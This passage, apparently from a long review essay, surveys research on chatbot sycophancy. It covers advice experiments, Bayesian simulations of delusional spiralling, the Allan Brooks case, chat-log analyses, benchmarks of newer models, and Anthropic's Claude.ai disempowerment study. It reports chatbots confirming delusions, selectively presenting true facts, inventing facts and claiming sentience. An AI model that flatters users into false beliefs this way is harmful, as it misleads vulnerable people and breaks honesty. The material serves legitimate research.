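Part of the effect comes from how the tasks work. Three of them offered only two options, so someone who leaned towards a policy and would have voted for it anyway could only change in one direction. When the researchers replaced these choices with ratings of how sure people were that an option was best, the estimated narrowing fell from 0.21 standard deviations to 0.13, which is the safer figure to rely on.

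### Closer together or closer to the truth

A narrower gap doesn't mean people are right more often. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 50, and two groups would answer 40 and 60 on average. A chatbot that convinces both groups the answer is 70 eliminates the gap but doubles each group's error from 10 to 20.

Conlon and Schwardmann could check accuracy in the seven tasks with a correct answer, such as the tax estimate. In those tasks, the baseline chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the movement was learning. The other 23 tasks had no correct answer. Two people who would have sent a stranger $0.50 and $2.50 may both have known what they wanted, and moving them closer together isn't obviously an improvement.

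The researchers also report that people became surer of their final choices, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in tasks without one. They take this as a sign that people found the advice informative. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more and appeared to improve accuracy less. Certainty is therefore a poor guide to whether advice has helped, especially where nobody can check the answer.

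### What can reconcile the two studies

Much of the conflict between the studies disappears when their comparisons match. Both find that people hold more firmly to their position when a chatbot agrees with them more. If Conlon and Schwardmann had tested only their two chatbots, they would have reported that extra sycophancy widened the gap by 0.18 standard deviations. That would have seemed to support Cheng and colleagues, who compared approval with open disapproval. The remaining dispute is whether an ordinary chatbot leaves people more entrenched than no chatbot, which only Conlon and Schwardmann tested.

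They attribute the narrowing to the information that came with the agreement. A made-up example shows how a slanted reply can still weaken someone's leaning. Suppose there are five good arguments for buying shares and five against. A woman starts at even odds and, like the parent weighing studies of school starting times, doubles her odds for each argument in favour and halves them for each one against. She has thought of four in favour and one against, so her odds are 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. The chatbot's reply repeats those five arguments and adds some new ones.

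| Arguments in the reply | Share that support her leaning | Her odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for, 3 against | 63% | 4 to 1 (80%) |
| 5 for, 2 against | 71% | 8 to 1 (89%) |
| 5 for, 1 against | 83% | 16 to 1 (94%) |

All three replies favour her side, but the most balanced one makes her less sure because most of the arguments it adds to those she already knew support the other side. People tend to have thought of more arguments for their own view, so they can learn more about the opposing view even from a reply slanted mildly towards their own. This effect disappears as the slant grows, which fits the results for the more sycophantic chatbot.

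Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that mild flattery may make people more willing to listen to an objection, and that users may have learned to discount a chatbot's praise. The data are evidence against some rival explanations. If sycophancy had put people off, the more sycophantic chatbot should have narrowed the gap more, but it narrowed it less. Extra time to think doesn't seem to explain the result either, since the gap narrowed no more in tasks where people deliberated longer.

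A chatbot can calculate a tax bill, but it can contribute less to a family argument because it gets only one side and can't tell how the other person felt. It would help most by asking about that person, which the approving chatbot rarely did. Users also find it more unpleasant to admit fault than to revise an estimate. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, but their moral tasks mostly concerned money, strangers and public policy, not whether the participant had behaved badly. They acknowledge that agreement could have stronger effects on questions tied to a person's identity or self-image.

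The studies also measured different things. People can easily tell a researcher that they were in the right, and someone who feels that way may still apologise to keep the peace. In the live chats, approval changed people's willingness to make amends about half as much as it changed their feeling of being right. Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning people with a current conflict to an ordinary chatbot or to none, and then finding out what they actually did.

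When Conlon and Schwardmann let participants say which tasks they wanted a chatbot's help with, participants asked for it more often on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones. But people also commonly ask chatbots for personal advice. A Korean blog post by Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "People are the ones who choose agreeable AI"), cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI. Of these, 44.1% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of that group said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice.

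### Political attitudes and a hidden rule

Many people already know the main arguments on both sides of political questions, so an ordinary chatbot may have little to add. Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied attitudes to four highly polarised issues. Conlon and Schwardmann summarise the result for standard models as no effect on attitudes. Models instructed to be sycophantic, or to be the opposite, sometimes shifted them. On this summary, the title's claim applies to chatbots that researchers had made more agreeable, not to default assistants.

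In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a puzzle in which agreement is particularly unhelpful. In the classic version, which the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try to discover it by testing other sequences. Many guess "even numbers that rise by two" and try 8, 10, 12, which also fits. But the real rule is "any rising numbers", and 8, 10, 12 fits both rules, so the test doesn't distinguish between them. Trying 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is too narrow.

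The experiment had 557 participants. Some received feedback that confirmed their guess about a rule, some received feedback that challenged it, and others used an unmodified GPT chatbot. Batista and Griffiths predicted that the unmodified chatbot would make people more confident than challenging feedback would, and less likely to find the rule. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that using AI may heighten confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour support for existing beliefs.

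If so, the default assistant can have opposite effects in different tasks. When a user asks for a tax estimate, a chatbot can agree with the user's leaning and still explain the correct method. In Wason's puzzle, the user learns only from a result that contradicts the guess, so a chatbot that supplies more examples that fit the guess teaches the user nothing. Each example can still feel like a passed test, and formal models of delusional spiralling start from this effect.

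### Whether people prefer agreement

Training on approval makes a chatbot more agreeable only if people prefer agreement. Cheng and colleagues found that they did. Participants rated approving replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. They were also about 13% more willing to use the approving chatbot again, both in the experiments with imagined disputes and varied wording and in those with real conflicts, and they had more trust in its ability and honesty. The increase in rated quality was no larger when people discussed their own conflict than when they imagined someone else's. This is weak evidence against the idea, raised earlier in discussing reward models, that people favour agreement more when they judge replies to their own messages.

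People readily prefer a sycophantic chatbot to one that calls their behaviour unacceptable, so comparisons with other styles are more informative. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, well above the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that its advice was objective.

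Lee describes an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026) in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model without special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again, but with the challenging one they felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The model without special instructions had about the same effects on enjoyment and engagement as the validating chatbot.

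That similarity is only approximate. If the groups were equal in size, each had 146 people, and a study of that size would more often than not miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The measures Lee reports also don't show whether anyone changed their mind or made a better decision. But the result fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that ordinary models endorse users about as often as a model instructed to approve.

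Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite preference when they made a chatbot more agreeable than usual. On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. These effects are tiny. By comparison, participants rated GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o.

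People may therefore like about as much agreement as chatbots already offer. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies have already adjusted their models to users' taste. They sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models, and all of them raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Since 2024, newer models have shown no significant trend towards greater sycophancy. If they are right, companies that train on approval have little reason to make their chatbots either more or less sycophantic.

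The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for economic tasks than for personal ones. Of these studies, only Hall and Hart's compared a default assistant with a validating chatbot on participants' own relationship problems, and it was probably too small to detect a slight preference for either. An average preference can also hide a minority who want much more validation, and the simulations by Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to single out such users. Participants also gave their ratings within minutes of the conversation, before the advice could lead to an investment loss or a rift with a sister.

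## Delusional spiralling in long conversations

In delusional spiralling, a person grows more confident in an outlandish belief over a long conversation in which the chatbot keeps confirming it. The experiments on advice lasted minutes, but the best-known cases of spiralling took weeks.

In May 2025, soon after OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter living near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. He talked with it for 300 hours over 21 days and came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. He had no history of mental illness. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman told his story in the *New York Times*, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*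 carries their account. Fortune (2025), citing the *Times*, reports that he broke free of the delusion with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

Journalists often call such cases "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Delusions are fixed beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence, while psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganised thought. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) describes a typical course that begins with harmless everyday use and drifts gradually as the chatbot affirms and amplifies unusual beliefs. It adds that nobody has yet established a causal relationship.

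### A model of a rational user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether spiralling requires any faulty reasoning by the user. They simulated an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. In the simulation they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

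1. The user states an opinion, chosen according to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing towards the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability $\pi$ it replies sycophantically, choosing whatever claim most strengthens the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
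4. The user revises her belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The chatbot in this model only validates each of her messages. It isn't trying to convince her that vaccines are dangerous, so any lasting false belief is a by-product of the conversation.

Each fact multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, because a fact is 1.5 times as likely to point towards the truth as towards the falsehood (0.6 divided by 0.4). Chandra and colleagues call a spiral catastrophic if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. Starting from even odds, she would need to hear 12 more facts for the falsehood than against it to become that sure.

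They ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and happened in half of all conversations when every reply was sycophantic. In that case, the chatbot confirms whichever opinion the user states first.

The researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, to test whether sycophancy had an effect beyond that of false information. This chatbot caused some spirals, but significantly fewer, because its inventions didn't depend on what the user had said and so didn't reinforce her latest opinion.

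### How true facts can mislead

Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true facts, though it could still choose between the two facts it had drawn. Spirals became rarer but remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

A constructed example shows how much selection can do. A user gives a false claim a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and takes the chatbot to be impartial. There are 25 relevant facts, all true, of which ten support the claim and 15 oppose it. Each supporting fact multiplies her odds by 1.5 and each opposing fact divides them by 1.5, so after $s$ supporting and $o$ opposing facts her odds are

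$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1.5^{\,s-o}$$

If the chatbot reports ten facts in the same proportions as the full set, she hears four in support and six against, and her belief falls to about 5%. If it reports only the ten supporting facts, her belief rises to about 87%. Checking each statement wouldn't help her, because none is false. She would have to look for the 15 facts that the chatbot left out.

In the simulation, which facts the chatbot selects also depends on what she says, which creates a feedback loop. When she states the falsehood, a sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts can support it unless both of its facts are evidence against it. The chance of finding support is therefore $1 - 0.6^2$, or 64%, compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot. As she becomes surer of the falsehood, she states it more often and so hears more support for it.

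The paper's settings imply that once her confidence in the falsehood passes a tipping point, it tends to keep rising. The table gives this tipping point for three degrees of sycophancy.

| Sycophantic replies | Chatbot that may invent facts | Chatbot limited to true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | None |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

Limiting the chatbot to true facts makes the tipping point harder to reach, but doesn't remove it when sycophancy is common. Even without a tipping point, a run of unlucky draws can bring the user to 99% confidence in a false belief, and sycophancy makes such runs more likely.

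### Why a warning doesn't fully help

Brooks eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy, as did Eugene Torres, a New York accountant who had come to believe he was trapped in a false universe. Both kept spiralling after that. Chandra and colleagues therefore simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often. The simulated user estimates this from the chatbot's replies while also judging the question under discussion.

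Spirals became much rarer. But when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still significantly more common with a chatbot that could invent facts than with an impartial one. Above 50%, the rate fell because the chatbot agreed so constantly that the user noticed and stopped trusting its replies.

Extending the constructed example shows why moderate slant is harder to discount. Suppose the user now thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be impartial or slanted, and that a slanted one would give supporting facts 70% of the time whether or not the claim is true. If she hears seven supporting facts and three opposing ones, her belief in the false claim rises from 10% to 15%. An unsuspecting user's belief would rise to 36%, so the warning helps a good deal. If all ten facts support the claim, the warned user's belief rises to only 12%, because such a one-sided set is strong evidence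 that the chatbot is slanted. She can't dismiss the seven-to-three mix as easily, since an impartial chatbot might well have produced it if the claim were true.

Warned users were more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that stated only true facts than to one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selecting true facts leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing false ones. If so, a company that eliminated its chatbot's false statements without reducing its sycophancy would make the remaining slant harder for warned users to detect.

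The researchers present their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That claim is too strong for real life, because she hears about the question only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, whereas a real person can ask a friend or a second chatbot, as Brooks did. She also starts at 50%, and few people would think a levitation beam that likely. Someone who starts at one in a million would need 46 more facts for the claim than against it to reach 99%. People may instead get there through a series of smaller steps, each fairly plausible given the last, but the model doesn't represent this because it has only one question.

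The simulation's result also doesn't conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that a mildly sycophantic chatbot weakened people's leanings, probably because they already knew the arguments for their own side. In the simulation, every fact is new, whichever side it supports, and a repeated point would count as new evidence. In a long conversation that keeps returning to the same idea, a person who doesn't notice the repetition could also count it as new evidence.

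### Case reports and chat logs

Chandra and colleagues cite a count of almost 300 cases by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them. Clinicians have described a few cases in more detail, and in some of these the chatbot was clearly not the only cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with drug-induced mania. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already had a diagnosis of psychosis when his parents reported that he was spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. These cases fit the mechanism that Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*,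 in which a person's existing vulnerability combines with the chatbot's sycophancy and false statements. The cases don't show how the illness would have developed without a chatbot.

Chat logs at least record what the chatbots wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of whom came from a support group. Most of the chats with an identifiable model were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled every message, and on a test sample its labels matched the majority of human raters about 78% of the time.

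The study marked 15.5% of users' messages as delusional. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. More than 70% of their messages counted as sycophantic, but that category includes summarising what the user has just said, which a good listener also does. The 37.5% figure is therefore more informative.

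Conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient. Absorbed users may both invite such messages and keep talking, so the messages themselves may not have prolonged the conversations. But a reward for continued conversation, like Chai's, would favour such messages either way.

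All the logs came from people who had been harmed, and Moore and colleagues left out any that showed no sign of delusions. The percentages therefore describe only bad cases and can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

### Who influences whom

The same messages could appear if the chatbot merely echoed delusions that were developing anyway. Radio and television have long featured in people's delusions without necessarily causing them. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this alternative on almost the same set of logs. They built a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, though this effect fades over time. They compared a version in which the chatbot and user influence each other with one in which the chatbot does not influence the user.

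The two-way version fitted the logs much better. The table shows the estimated strength of each influence, in log-odds, and how quickly it fades.

| Influence | Strength | Turns until it halves |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |

A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted somewhat longer. Over whole conversations, the largest cumulative influence was that of the chatbot's messages on its own later ones. On average, this influence roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional. A chatbot processes the conversation so far before each reply, so a claim it accepted earlier can affect its later replies even if the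 user has stopped pressing it.

This method shows that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's later ones, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. It can't rule out a third cause, such as a manic episode that worsens for other reasons and shows first in the user's questions. The labelling could also exaggerate the link. The program read the three preceding messages along with each one it labelled, so it might have labelled a user's "yes, go on" as delusional because of the chatbot's message before it. Mehta and colleagues say the decisive experiment, which would deliberately vary how chatbots respond to people at risk, would be unethical.

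### Estimates across all users

OpenAI has estimated how many of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Even a tiny share can be many people. Sam Altman has remarked that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people" (quoted by Chandra and colleagues).

Such a number may not measure harm, because people who already have psychosis or mania also use chatbots. If 0.1% of a billion users would have shown these signs in a given week anyway, OpenAI would count a million of them even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The number is still useful for planning how a chatbot should respond to people who are unwell. To learn how many people became unwell because of a chatbot, researchers would need to know who was ill beforehand and compare similar people who used it more and less.

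Automated counts of rare messages can also be quite inaccurate. Moore and colleagues checked the 133 messages that their program had marked as expressing violent thoughts and confirmed only 82. They recommend caution about any percentage that is based on a language model's labels.

### Tests of newer models and simple instructions

Since researchers can't ethically experiment on people at risk, they test how chatbots respond to simulated users or to old conversations. An early benchmark, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), tested eight models on 16 scenarios each. In 39.8% of these runs, the model never offered a safety intervention, such as suggesting professional help. That share ranged from 6.25% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 68.75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

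In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns in which another language model played a user drawn to conspiracies or grand theories. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and bad advice, though GPT-5 still rarely pushed back. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API, which software developers use, as it did in the interface. Most automated tests use the API, so they may misjudge what ordinary users see.

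*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 distressed users in 16-turn conversations, both with and without a delusion, to test whether simple instructions to the model help. Without such instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%.

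The researchers then tried several remedies on the four open models:

- A fixed instruction to put safety first reduced confirmation slightly, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15).
- Having the model assess the user's distress before replying didn't reduce confirmation.
- Having it check for delusional beliefs was not enough by itself (p = 0.29).
- Having it check for delusional beliefs and then write guidance on how to reply reduced confirmation significantly (p = 0.011).

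The models could already recognise distress, so they seem to have lacked a cue that a delusion calls for a different response. But the remedy that worked depends on the model spotting delusions itself. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of turns in which the user was only distressed. The users were simulated, and the conversations were far shorter than Brooks's.

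*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from the real conversations of 18 affected users. Each model was given the conversation up to a user's message and wrote the next reply, which another model judged. The table shows how often replies endorsed a delusion or showed related behaviour, such as claiming to be sentient.

| Source of the replies | Share of replies |
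|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |

The original chatbots' rate is a poor baseline because the researchers chose these excerpts for their harmful replies. GPT-4o wrote most of the originals, yet its rate dropped to 50.3% when it answered the same messages again. GPT-5.4 is still a large improvement on that figure. Progress hasn't been steady, though, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

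GPT-5.4's 15.6% is compatible with the rate of under 5% that Aquilina and colleagues found for GPT-5.5, because the models, measures and starting points differ. The simulated conversations began normally, while *DelusionEval* placed each model in a conversation where another chatbot had already been encouraging the user. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Tests that use a single message would miss this effect. According to Longreads (2025), Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, told the *Times* that in long conversations chatbots can find it hard to recognise that they have wandered into absurd territory.

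This may also explain why a second chatbot could help Brooks. A Gemini model supported delusions in 64.1% of its replies when it took over someone else's delusional conversation, but Brooks started a new conversation with Gemini, without the three weeks of agreement in his earlier one. Starting a new conversation may have mattered more than changing chatbots, though one case isn't enough to show that.

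## Real Claude conversations and a month-long trial of ChatGPT

Logs from people harmed by chatbots can't show how often harmful conversations happen. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot service, from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain, two of the four authors, work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, language models rated the conversations and summarised common patterns, and no person read the transcripts.

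### Distortion that could happen and distortion that did

Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered in a situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

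A transcript rarely reveals what a user values or did afterwards. The researchers therefore mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. It has three forms:

- Reality distortion potential, when the chatbot could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a questionable suspicion.
- Value judgement distortion potential, when the user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
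- Action distortion potential, when the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by having the chatbot write their messages to a partner.

Each form has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a minor error is mild, endorsing a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion or supplying made-up information is severe.

The researchers call distortion "actualised" if the transcript contains explicit signs that it happened. For beliefs, the user has to say that they hold a false belief more firmly or have acted on it. "I'm convinced now" can count, but "That makes sense" doesn't. The man who asked about magnesium became more certain without saying so, so this method would miss the change.

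Even an explicit sign doesn't prove that Claude changed anyone's mind. A user who already believed that someone was watching them and thanked Claude for confirming it would count as a case of actual distortion. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether that user would have been just as sure without Claude.

### How the classifiers worked

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as requests to fix code. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one for the three forms of potential. It also rated four conditions that might increase the risk: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. It looked for actual distortion only where it had found moderate or severe potential.

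To check the ratings, a person rated 50 other conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus's rating matched the person's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe", so the second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The researchers checked the classifiers for actual distortion less thoroughly. They revised the classifiers' instructions until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of examples. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the first filter wrongly discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential.

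Opus found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of the sample, or about 1,140 conversations. If it had wrongly given that rating to 1% of the conversations that passed the filter, about 1,100 of these would be errors. A test on 50 conversations is too small to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one near zero. Claude models were also judging Claude's replies and may have missed the errors those replies contained. Sharma and colleagues say that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates. They have published their instructions to the classifiers, so other companies could run the same analysis.

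### How common the flagged conversations were

| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs of distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs of distorted actions | 0.018% |
| Signs of distorted value judgements | None found |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | About 0.3% |

The second row includes conversations with moderate as well as severe potential to distort beliefs, so the first two rows don't mean that most conversations with severe potential led to false beliefs. The researchers' closer analysis covered 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential. If those were nearly all such conversations, about one in ten showed signs of actual distortion.

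The rates varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one form of distortion, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. The 8% figure covers all three forms, so it isn't an estimate of how often Claude misleads people about their relationships. Much of it may come from people who wanted help wording a message, since the closer analysis included 13,172 conversations with potential to distort actions, nearly twice as many as those with potential to distort beliefs.

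Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. This assumes that the chatbot and its users resemble Claude and its users, but the researchers expect rates to differ substantially between companies.

The number of people affected is harder to estimate because the study looked at each conversation separately. If severe cases were spread evenly, someone who had 300 conversations in a year would have about a 20% chance of at least one. But severe cases are probably concentrated among a small group of users who return to the same subject, so the risk would be much higher for them and much lower for most people.

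The researchers say actual distortion is probably more common than they estimated, since people may never notice a false belief or may not return to tell the chatbot about it. That is plausible, but it holds only if the classifiers produced few false alarms.

### Why Claude confirmed more than it invented

Among conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation of something the user already thought. False precision, such as a confident forecast of when an ex-partner would get in touch, was the second most common. Diagnosing an absent person as a narcissist, making up information and reading tarot cards were less common. The beliefs at risk were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling.

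Validation was more common than invention largely because users usually supplied the belief. Typically, a user described a suspicion and asked for confirmation, Claude agreed, and the user built further claims on the answer. In most of the patterns the researchers identified, the distortion grew as the conversation went on, as it does in the simulated spirals of Chandra and colleagues. In one group of severe cases, users kept bringing up technical glitches and coincidences, and Claude treated them as proof of organised stalking, with phrases like "SMOKING GUN".

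How the researchers measured distortion may explain part of this pattern. Under the classifiers' instructions, wrong calculations and faulty code didn't count as distortion, and the first filter discarded ordinary factual questions. A model that reads only the transcript can also recognise emphatic agreement more easily than a plausible invented fact. The finding therefore describes conversations that already look risky, not all the false things Claude tells people.

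Users who showed signs of distorted beliefs had sometimes acted on them, for example by ending a relationship or confronting someone they suspected. Most still held those beliefs. Users who had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude often regretted it immediately, and some felt the words weren't their own.

### The rise in rated conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied change over time using 563,612 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share with signs of distorted beliefs reached about 1% in August 2025 and then fell partway back. People choose which conversations to rate, so these shares can't be compared with those in the random sample.

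The rise began around May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The new models could have caused some of it, but a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump, and the rise continued over several months. Personal topics also became more common in the rated conversations, but that can't fully explain the rise either, because the rates also went up within the riskiest topics. Signs of vulnerability increased too, which could mean that more vulnerable people were using Claude or giving ratings, or that users had become more willing to talk about their problems.

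Better models could also raise the flagged share by reducing other complaints. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, and half are about software. Of the other half, 20 are flagged. If the model gets better at coding and 400 of the software users stop rating it, the same 20 flagged conversations are now out of 600, and the flagged share rises from 2% to 3.3%. Software's share of rated conversations did fall during the period. But the flagged share also rose within topics such as relationships, and this explanation works less well there because fewer of those ratings would have concerned a technical failure.

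Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause. Giving the same set of user messages to older and newer models would separate changes in the models from changes in the users.

### Whether users and reward models favour such conversations

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of rated conversations. For each of the three forms, the share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential. It was also above average where users showed signs of adopting false beliefs, but well below average where they had taken actions they regretted.

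Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may not notice when their beliefs become distorted, and so don't penalise the chatbot for it. This is reasonable, but the contrast with actions comes partly from the definitions. The classifier counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret or recognised that it went against their own judgement, so we should expect low ratings in those cases. It didn't require regret to count a false belief as distorted.

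Timing could also explain a little of the higher approval, because flagged conversations became more common while the thumbs-up share for all conversations rose, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If flagged conversations were twice as common from June 2025 as before, and users rated them no differently from others in the same month, their average approval would be about 80.7%. A gap of one percentage point therefore wouldn't show that users liked flagged conversations more.

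The monthly figures are weaker evidence. In months when people rated more conversations about mental health, a larger share of those conversations was flagged, with a correlation of 0.92. But both figures tended to rise over the year, so they would almost certainly be correlated even if neither affected the other.

The main difficulty is that the ratings come from different conversations. Someone seeking reassurance may rate more generously than someone with a broken program, although the researchers found the same pattern within every topic. The effect of training a chatbot on feedback depends on how users would rate different replies to the same message, as in the business-plan example, and these ratings don't show whether a more cautious reply would have been rated higher.

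The researchers came closer to that comparison when they tested a preference model, another name for a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial conversations, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering replies. Claude Opus 4.5 judged which replies supported distortion. The researchers then used the preference model for best-of-N selection, the method Chai used. The share of disempowering replies changed little as the number of candidates grew, so training on this preference model alone would probably neither create the problem nor remove it.

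This result is better evidence about how directly a chatbot gives advice than about false beliefs. The test mixed all three forms of distortion, the judging was noisy, and some of the replies counted as disempowering look harmless. In one example, a tired user who hadn't eaten by early afternoon asked the chatbot to decide what they should do next. Both replies recommended eating first. The one counted as disempowering gave this as an instruction, while the other asked what seemed more doable. The preference model scored the instruction much higher, and many hungry people would probably prefer it too.

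### A month of daily conversations with ChatGPT

Researchers working with OpenAI ran a randomised trial in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed how this affected whom the participants wanted to talk to about personal issues.

The trial randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. It also assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, but that comparison was for other research questions. Before and after the 28 days, participants were asked separately whether they would choose AI and whether they would choose a human for talking about personal issues, so they could choose both.

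| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
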